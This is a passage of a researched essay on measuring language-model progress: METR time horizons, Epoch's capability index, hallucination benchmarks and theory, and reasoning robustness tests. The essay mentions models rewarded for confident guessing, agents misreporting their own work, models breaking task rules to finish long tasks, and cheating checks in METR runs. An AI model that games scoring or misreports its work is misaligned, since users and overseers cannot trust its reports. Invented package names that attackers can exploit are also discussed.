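Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested this on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam collection. They replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the probability the model gave the correct choice, and with a related continuous score. Performance still began to improve only once pretraining loss fell below a certain threshold. In at least one case, the reason for a threshold is clear. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval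 task that a network needs a minimum number of layers to solve at a given difficulty, whatever the scoring method.

So scoring explains many of the jumps but probably not all. A smoother score also doesn't necessarily help with forecasting. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) looked at a word-unscrambling task on which partial credit rose steadily with scale at first and then leveled off. Partial credit was not closely related to the share of words that models unscrambled exactly, so even a perfect forecast of partial credit would have predicted that share poorly. Users usually care about the exact answer, since one wrong digit makes a sum wrong.

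Proponents of the first-step view therefore cannot use a loss curve to predict when models will gain a particular ability, nor can skeptics treat a score that has stayed flat as proof that models never will.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Averaging over many tasks partly avoids this problem, because jumps at different scales average out to a gradual rise. METR does this with its time horizon, which it expresses in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

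METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete each task as fast as they can. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR typically collects about four attempts per task. For 29% of tasks it has no valid human time and uses an expert's estimate. The professionals start with no background knowledge of the project, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours.

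METR then runs each model on the same tasks, six times per task, in a harness that gives it tools. Software scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. The next step is to fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the human time t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log2(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. It is zero when the odds are even, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). A larger α means a more capable model, and β sets how much the odds worsen each time task length doubles.

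Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes. With t in minutes, those two points imply an α of about 3.9 and a β of about 0.41. Doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by about a third. The curve is quite flat, so the model should fail nearly one in five one-hour tasks but succeed on about a third of 40-hour tasks.

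METR's 50% figure measures task length by how long people take, though it is often misread as how long a model can work alone. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% is also an average, and the odds vary between tasks of the same length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

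### From seven months to less than four

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The overall doubling time stayed at 196 days, but the estimate for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied annual growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold.

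Part of that faster rate came from the new tasks, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty than the old ones. It also timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

METR's estimates became very imprecise as models began to succeed on the longest tasks. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 3 hours to about 12 hours. Its first estimate for Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours, although the longest task in the set took about 30 hours. METR calculated the figure of 11 hours 59 minutes after correcting a mistake in its curve fitting in March. In May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

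*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, reports METR's next measurement, which used much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach a working month after two more doublings, in about seven months. Kwa and colleagues projected in 2025 that models would automate many month-long software tasks within five years, if the study's results carried over to real work.

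Outside checks have changed the estimated rate of growth less than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis, including the uncertainty in the human times. No variation moved the doubling time by as much as 10%, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

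Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem when they estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 models and compared it with the time the task takes people. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. However, when they plotted an ability score without converting it into human time, the result was almost identical to METR's trend, so the steady growth is not just a product of measuring difficulty in hours.

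### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI covers a wider range of tests by combining many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which comes from educational testing. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores.

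This makes it possible to compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose model A has taken only an easy benchmark, model C only a hard one, and model B both. B's two scores show how much harder the hard benchmark is, which links A to C. The zero point and the size of a point are arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Each added point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a constant factor. A straight line on the ECI is therefore similar to a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart, but ECI points don't translate into human work.

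The formula does not use release dates or compute, yet the best scores rise in roughly straight lines over time. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the rate at 14 points a year for reasoning models, starting with o1 in September 2024, and 6 for earlier models. The record rose from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. No model had beaten Fable 5 by mid-August, which left the record 2 points below the trend line, within the expected range.

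The start and cause of the acceleration are less clear. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons to October 2024. In Epoch's table, the record score rose only from 126.2 to 126.5 in the year after GPT-4, then rose by almost 8 points between February and October 2024 with non-reasoning models alone. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so the timing is uncertain, but reasoning training can hardly explain the whole acceleration.

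Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration more carefully, by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and comparing how well they predicted the later part. Progress had sped up on the ECI, on METR's horizons and on an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines fitted these records best, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. On a fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working machine-learning code and no outside tools, and Epoch thinks developers have not focused reasoning training on that kind of work. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the comparison could easily have missed a change.

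A single index can also hide very uneven progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely difficult mathematics problems. Its lead in office software is much smaller. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, gave it 69% on a benchmark of business workflows, against 67% for Grok 4.6 and 60% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On longer office assignments, Astra's analysis was better than its predecessor's but its presentation was worse.

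Two developers' internal indexes show different trends over the past year. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up from using AI in its research. According to Decrypt, the company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organizational investment. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain but had no decisive evidence.

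These reports do not necessarily conflict. The companies use different indexes and train different models, and one may have sped up while the other did not. Steady growth at Google DeepMind would also fit Epoch's finding if most of the acceleration came in 2024.

### Progress per year and progress per dollar

METR and Epoch both plot ability against the date, so their charts do not show how much more compute each gain took. The Epoch estimates that Ord cites allow a rough calculation. In them, more compute and better methods together amounted to a twelvefold increase in compute each year. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, so each doubling took about 3.8 times as much of this effective compute. At the 131-day rate, each doubling took about 2.4 times as much. These are large increases, but far smaller than the 49 to 91 times needed to halve the reducible part of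 the loss. The calculation leaves out the compute used to run models and assumes that the twelvefold rate held throughout.

Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

METR defends its exponential curve on the grounds that linear and hyperbolic curves fit worse, and that it has seen no sign of the slowdown that would justify a curve that levels off. This is good evidence for the past trend, but it does not help predict what would happen if spending stopped growing. A commenter on the forum post *METR Time Horizons* expected progress to slow once reinforcement learning took up a large share of developers' compute, because they could no longer easily multiply the amount used for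 it by ten or a hundred. The doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 does not show such a slowdown yet.

Some of the gain also comes from test-time compute. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra on short problems without letting it write out its reasoning, and estimated that its 50% horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The tasks differ from METR's, so the gap between this horizon and a working week is only suggestive. The same researchers had earlier predicted that horizons without written reasoning could pass 7 minutes by 2028, so the underlying model has evidently improved too, and faster than they expected.

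### Half the tasks, and a changing set of tasks

Most work requires far more reliability than the 50% success rate used to define a 50% horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) pointed out the large gap between 50% and 80% horizons. METR replies that the two have grown at similar rates, and it expects the same of horizons at higher success rates. It does not report a 99% horizon because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate. For example, the curve for Opus 4.6 gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, which is too unreliable to take literally.

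The 50% and 80% horizons do not grow at similar rates between every pair of models. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had a 50% horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes and an 80% horizon of 55 minutes. Two months later, Opus 4.6 nearly doubled the 50% horizon but raised the 80% horizon by only about a quarter. Given how wide the intervals are, this difference could be noise. Still, a jump in the 50% horizon can overstate how much more work someone could safely hand over.

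Saturation is a problem for any long-running measure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that progress is outpacing the evaluations meant to track it. METR has to keep adding longer tasks, and it acknowledged in January that each addition slightly changes what it is measuring. Nguyen and Fithian add that difficulty may not keep rising with human time in the same way beyond the current range. A set of week-long tasks could have a flat stretch like the one between 2 and 30 minutes, and the horizon would then rise sharply without much improvement in the models.

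Epoch's method handles saturation better, because old and new benchmarks overlap and a saturated one only stops adding information about the best models. But as more benchmarks saturate, fewer results determine the top scores. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is almost half a year of progress at the current rate.

### Tasks that a program can check

The objection most relevant to the goal is about the choice of tasks. METR's main set is mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, deliberately designed to have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Reasoning training also rewards success that a program can check. A method that could learn nothing else would still improve quickly on these tasks, so the gains do little to rule out that kind of dead end.

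METR accepts much of this. It does not claim that a model with an eight-hour horizon can automate an eight-hour job, because most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that software cannot score. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with horizons of very different lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. It has also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program does. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that the time a task takes humans was a poor guide to models' success at understanding video, and a separate study that found the same across a broad range of labor-market tasks.

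Epoch similarly warns that all three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately targeted. Progress may have been slower where answers are harder to check.

METR's November update included some tasks of that harder kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results come from a single round of tests, and without earlier scores we can't tell whether models are improving at such work or how fast.

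## Hallucination: fewer false statements, or different ones?

Success rates count every failure the same, but a failure the user can see does much less harm than one that looks like a success. A doctor who asks a model for a drug's dosage and gets "I don't know" can look it up, but one who gets a confident wrong answer may prescribe that dose. Bar-Hillel had the same worry about translations that were smooth and mostly right.

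Language models look more like a sound approach if hallucinations become rarer as models improve. If hallucinations persist, or are replaced by ones that readers are less likely to catch, the method may lack something that more of the same won't supply. The test also applies to errors in multi-step reasoning and to agents that misreport their own work, but researchers have a clearer theory of false statements of fact.

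### Why true text still produces false statements

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports three attempts to get Adam Kalai's birthday from the language model DeepSeek-V3, which was told to respond only if it knew. The model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, was born in the autumn.

Such errors do not require errors in the training text. Kalai and colleagues proved this by comparing writing with an easier job, judging whether a finished statement is valid. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half random falsehoods. A language model can sort the pile if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. When the same model writes, its error rate is at least

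2 × (share of the pile it sorts wrongly) − V/E − δ

V/E is the number of valid responses divided by the number of false ones, which is tiny for birthdays because every person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. If the training text never mentions someone's birthday, the model can do no better than chance at telling valid responses from false ones, so it misclassifies half of them. The formula then puts its error rate near 100%, as we would expect from picking dates at random.

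The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. A model can avoid errors by being badly calibrated, for example by answering "I don't know" to everything. But pretraining discourages this, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities. A model with a lower loss may therefore still invent birthdays.

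Kalai and colleagues also estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, about a fifth of future sightings will probably be of new species. Similarly, the share of facts that appear only once indicates how many facts the text leaves out.

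Models can learn to avoid errors that follow a pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that large models rarely misspell words or forget to close parentheses. A better method can also remove such errors. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK," DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" across ten trials, while DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and counted one. The theory predicts that some errors will disappear with progress, but that false statements about rare facts will remain unless the model learns to abstain.

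### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Later training could teach a model to abstain, but most benchmarks discourage it. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know."

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing an answer correctly. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, the guess is worth 0.1 points on average and abstaining is worth 0. The model should always guess. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs 3 points. The guess is worth

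0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 points

so abstaining is much better. Guessing breaks even at 75% confidence, where 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes it worth answering only when confidence is above t. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to state such a threshold in their instructions, as some school exams do.

Human raters create a similar pressure. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model trained on their ratings can score higher by making something up than by admitting ignorance.

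Ranking models by accuracy can hide large differences in how often they give wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% correctly and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%. But o4-mini answered 75% of the questions wrongly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered only 26% wrongly because it declined to answer about half of them.

### What a hallucination rate counts

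A model that answers 80% of questions correctly and gets the rest wrong has a hallucination rate of 20% if the rate is the share of all answers that are false. Its rate is 100% if the rate is the share of failures that are false answers rather than partial answers or abstentions.

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, uses the second definition. It originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Its hallucination rate measures what a model does when it lacks the answer, so a model that knows very little can still do well. In September 2026, the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in the benchmark's rankings, at 1%. The benchmark's net score avoids this problem by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones.

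| Model | Test | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Wrong answers as share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% |

The last two rows follow from the scores in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Fable 5.1, for example, has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it must give wrong answers to 22% of the questions. It answers more questions correctly than Carbon but gives more than four times as many false answers.

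The type of question matters even more than the denominator. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search gets 95% of SimpleQA right. Even without search, GPT-5 models can write long answers on well-documented topics with only about 1% of claims false. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites both results as signs that older benchmarks have become too easy. On its own test, the same generation of models had hallucination rates above 60%.

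HalluHard has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the model under test must cite a source for each factual claim. A judging system then finds the sources, reads them in full where it can, and checks whether each source exists and supports the claim. In the first three fields, the hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail either test. In programming, it is the share of responses that invent a package, a function or something similar.

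### The record since 2020

The early record is patchy. Stanford's 2025 AI Index, quoted by Kalai and colleagues, noted that hallucination benchmarks had struggled to catch on. One exception was TruthfulQA, a 2021 set of questions that invite common misconceptions. At best, GPT-3 answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and larger models tended to do worse. Later training reduced these errors, so an error rate that rises with model size is not necessarily permanent.

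AA-Omniscience gives a better view of the past year. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly, and the best net score was 4.8. Soon afterwards, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a new high of 13 for Gemini 3 Pro, but the model's hallucination rate was 88%, the same as its predecessor's. GPT-5.1's rate was 81%.

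By September 2026 the best net score was 44. Artificial Analysis then replaced the benchmark with a new version of 3,000 questions. Removing saturated questions lowered most models' scores, but Gemini 4 Carbon leads the new version with 54 and has a hallucination rate of 11%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%. Leaked questions probably do not explain these scores, because the 86 models tested at the new version's launch did almost equally well on public and private questions.

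Progress has not been steady. The hallucination rate of OpenAI's models rose from 81% for GPT-5.1 to 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis found that Astra's accuracy also rose by 4 points, so the improvement did not come from refusing questions it could have answered.

HalluHard's results, from February 2026, also show improvement, but from a much worse starting point. Without web search, the average hallucination rate was 72% for GPT-5 and 59% for GPT-5.2. Larger models did better than smaller ones in the same family. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest rate, 30%, compared with 60% without it. More reasoning did not reliably help. On legal questions, Opus 4.5 did about equally well at low and high effort, partly because longer reasoning led to longer answers with more claims to get wrong.

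### Real sources and wrong details

The remaining errors are often harder to notice. HalluHard separates claims whose source is missing or wrong from claims that the source does not support. On research questions, web search cut missing or wrong sources from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning and from 39% to 7% for Opus 4.5. Unsupported claims remained more common, falling from 74% to 52% for GPT-5.2 and from 84% to 30% for Opus 4.5.

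False claims about real papers are harder to catch than invented papers, because checking them means reading the paper rather than just searching for its title. Fan and colleagues had two graduate students check about 120 claims by hand, which took around ten hours. Some of these false claims may occur because the models often could not open the PDF files that their searches found, a problem that a better harness could fix.

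Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, found a similar pattern in a test that didn't involve citations. They picked random people, businesses, paintings and other subjects from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked 25 models for a short overview of each that included three particular facts. For Robin Williams, these were his occupation, birthplace and children. An automatic filter checked whether the answer roughly matched a description of the subject. If it did, a second system checked the three facts.

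The share of answers about the wrong sort of thing was 55% for models of 8 to 32 billion parameters and 12% for the larger proprietary models. The share of wrong facts in the remaining answers differed less, at about 52% and 27%. Answers with two or three wrong facts were much rarer among the larger models, but about 40% of their answers still had exactly one, like the translations Bar-Hillel feared.

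However, Robertson and colleagues counted a fact as wrong if the model left it out. An overview that omits Williams's children is incomplete but contains no false statement, so 27% overstates the hallucination rate. Both kinds of error still clearly fell, and nothing here suggests that detailed errors became more common as models grew. They make up a larger share of the errors because the cruder ones fell faster.

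### Packages that nobody published

Programming offers a cleaner test because researchers can ask for things that certainly do not exist. For *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 requests that no program could satisfy and 91 similar ones that were possible. Some requests contradicted a known theorem, for example by asking for an exact count of the distinct items in a stream using a fixed amount of memory. Others mentioned a software package with a plausible but invented name. A correct answer had to point out the problem or offer something real in its place.

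Across 17 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), 54% of the responses to impossible requests were hallucinations and 31% were refusals. The models were not being cautious in general, since they wrongly refused only one of 1,547 possible requests. Size helped much more with theorems than with names:

| Model size | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible invented names | JavaScript and Rust packages only |
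|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters or fewer | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

When asked to use a JavaScript package called dotenv-vault-lite, which does not exist, 16 of the 17 models treated it as real. The largest, DeepSeek-V3.2, explained how to install and configure the package and added a security tip. This is dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models tend to invent, then wait for people to install it.

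The theory of rare facts helps explain the difference. Textbooks and forums often discuss famous impossibility results, but hardly anyone writes that a particular package does not exist. A model has to infer this from the name's absence from its training data, which is weak evidence because so many real packages are obscure.

Size may not be the cause of the improvement. The four smallest models date from 2023 and 2024 and the five largest from 2025 and 2026, so the larger models also had newer training. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which differ mainly in size, both had an overall rate of 46%. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, had a rate of 29%, while DeepSeek-V3.2, with more than twenty times as many parameters, had a rate of 53%. The second-largest model, MiniMax-M3, had a rate of only 31% for invented names, but it never answered 28 of the 361 prompts because it used its whole output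 budget on reasoning.

The rate also depended on wording. It was 64% when a request asked for an example for internal documentation and 43% when it came from someone learning the language. Wording may also help explain why these results differ from those of a smaller experiment by Fan and colleagues, in which models abstained more often on completely invented artworks and papers than on obscure real ones. That experiment used direct questions, whereas a request to use a package implies that the package exists.

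### False claims that lead to more

A model's own words become part of its input, so it can build on its mistakes. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studied this in open models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters from three families and concluded that larger ones are less reliable.

On the LongFact++ benchmark, Qwen3-0.6B got 63% of its claims wrong at the start of a response, and that share rose by 14% by the end. Qwen3-32B started at only 11%, but its share rose by 153%. These relative increases imply final error rates of about 72% for the small model and 28% for the large one. The large model was still far more accurate at the end, so the paper's title overstates the result. But accuracy does decline over a response, and the decline is worse on questions about subjects from real chat logs, where the same calculation gives final error rates of 92% for the small model and 85%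 for the large one.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer false claims after both true and false ones. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 1.71. Over the same range, the chance of a false claim after a true one fell from 74% to 29%, so the chance after a false one must have fallen from about 80% to 50%. The ratio rose because the chance fell more slowly after a false claim than after a true one.

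Chakrabarti also found that these follow-on errors are harder to detect. One common detector measures how much the meaning of a model's repeated answers varies, on the theory that guessing produces varied answers. Its readings were about 30% lower for follow-on errors than for the first error in a run, apparently because the model had already committed to the false premise. Steering the model away from words where it differed unusually from a stronger model removed 35% to 74% of the false claims. That is good evidence about the cause, but the method needs a stronger model for comparison, so it can't help the strongest model available.

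Results from small open models may not apply to the leading models. Chakrabarti tested no model above 32 billion parameters, and Dasu and colleagues tested none of the leading closed models. HalluHard included leading models of the time, and their hallucination rates also rose over the conversation on tasks that required citations. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later. On programming tasks, the rate fell because the follow-up questions became narrower.

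### Bad incentives or a built-in flaw

OpenAI says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. On this reading, models already have some of the information they need to decide when to abstain, and developers have trained them not to use it. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. In his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, about the paper he co-wrote with Kalai, Vempala says later training destroys calibration by punishing "I don't know" as much as an error.

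Several of the results fit this account. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B recognized the same share of subjects in KGHaluBench, but Llama abstained far more often and described the wrong thing in 30% of its answers, compared with 59% for Gemma. In 19% of the hallucinations in Dasu and colleagues' experiment, the model warned that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. The incentives have also begun to change. Artificial Analysis' main index now scores avoiding hallucinations separately from accuracy, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

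The opposing view is that false statements come from text prediction itself. Its most sweeping version is a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues, summarized in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. But the proof counts any mismatch with the correct answer as a hallucination, which would seem to include "I don't know." It also relies on limits that apply to every computable system, so it can't show whether language models in particular are a dead end. Kalai and colleagues point out that, in the ordinary sense of the word, a program never hallucinates if it answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else.

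That program is also nearly useless. A better version of the objection is that abstaining at the right moments requires a model to detect reliably what it doesn't know, and models seem unable to do this where false answers look most like true ones. The invented packages and the follow-on errors are both examples. A penalty for wrong answers helps only if the model's confidence is lower when it is wrong.

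For short factual questions, the past year's results favor the first reading. A flaw built into text prediction would not explain why Carbon answers about 5% of questions falsely and Fable 5.1 answers 22% falsely, since both learned by predicting text. The evidence is weaker for long answers with citations and for invented package names, where even the best results include many errors. Looking up package names would catch most of the invented ones, and needing to do so is little evidence of a dead end, since no human programmer has memorized the package registry. But a careful programmer checks an unfamiliar name before installing the package. If models do this only when a developer builds the check into the harness, skeptics can fairly say that the developer supplied what the model lacked.

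## Reasoning errors: from altered puzzles to long tasks

One wrong step in a calculation usually ruins the answer, whereas a wrong date in a biography leaves the rest intact. Researchers have looked for reasoning errors by altering problems that models already solve and by making problems longer. Since 2025 they have also had to study a different failure, in which a model completes a long task by breaking the task's rules.

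### Common and rare versions of a task

A model may solve a problem by applying the method or by drawing on a very similar problem in its training data. To find out which, researchers change the names, the numbers or an irrelevant detail and check whether accuracy falls. A model that applies the method should do about equally well on both versions. The comparison is fair only if the altered problem is no harder than the original and still has one clear answer, which is difficult to guarantee.

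In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) derived their alterations from the theory that a system trained mainly to predict Internet text should do better when a task is common in that text and when the correct answer is itself a likely piece of text, even if likelihood has nothing to do with correctness. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven simple tasks.

GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31 instead, it answered 457.6 rather than 490.2. GPT-4 also had to decode a cipher that moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common online as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but turned the same sentence into "Wait, we are not prepared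 for the apocalypse yet" when the shift was 12. It decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. When the task was to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones.

A year later the team repeated some of the tasks with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reported that o1 did about equally well on the common and rare versions. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%. But it used far more tokens on the second letters, and a gap between common and rare versions reappeared when the team made the sorting and cipher tasks harder. Reasoning training had made errors much rarer, but they still followed the same pattern. Accuracy on the cipher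 ranged from 47% to 92%, depending on how probable the answer was.

### New numbers and irrelevant kiwis

The best-known study of this kind is Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). It turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, into templates and filled each one with 50 different sets of names and numbers. It also included harder versions with extra clauses, and versions with a detail that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one of these, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

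| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically. The table supports this much better for the small model than for the large ones. Changing names and numbers made no real difference to GPT-4o, and only adding irrelevant details greatly reduced the performance of all four models.

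*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova and colleagues, ICLR Blogposts, 2025) then argued that several of the smaller drops were not statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that this follows from the critics' assumptions but rejected those assumptions. In their view, a student who understands a question should also solve every version that changes only the names, so it is wrong to treat each answer as a toss of a weighted coin. This reasonably describes an ideal reasoner, but a model can fall short of that ideal even if its average score does not drop.

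Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models with a method that accounts for some questions being harder than others. Only eight performed significantly differently on the new questions. Those questions contained larger numbers than the originals, and after the team adjusted for this, the difference remained significant for only four of the eight. For five of the eight, the difference disappeared under all four alternative prompts the team tried.

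In March 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* reran the test that adds irrelevant details to questions. Apple had not released the questions for that test, so the paper used 945 new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o, Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost about as much accuracy on them as models had in 2024. But GPT-5.5 classified the added details as irrelevant in only 117 of the questions. In one of the others, the added detail was that officials had later counted some of a player's three-point baskets as two-pointers, which could well change the total. On the 117, accuracy fell by at most two percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

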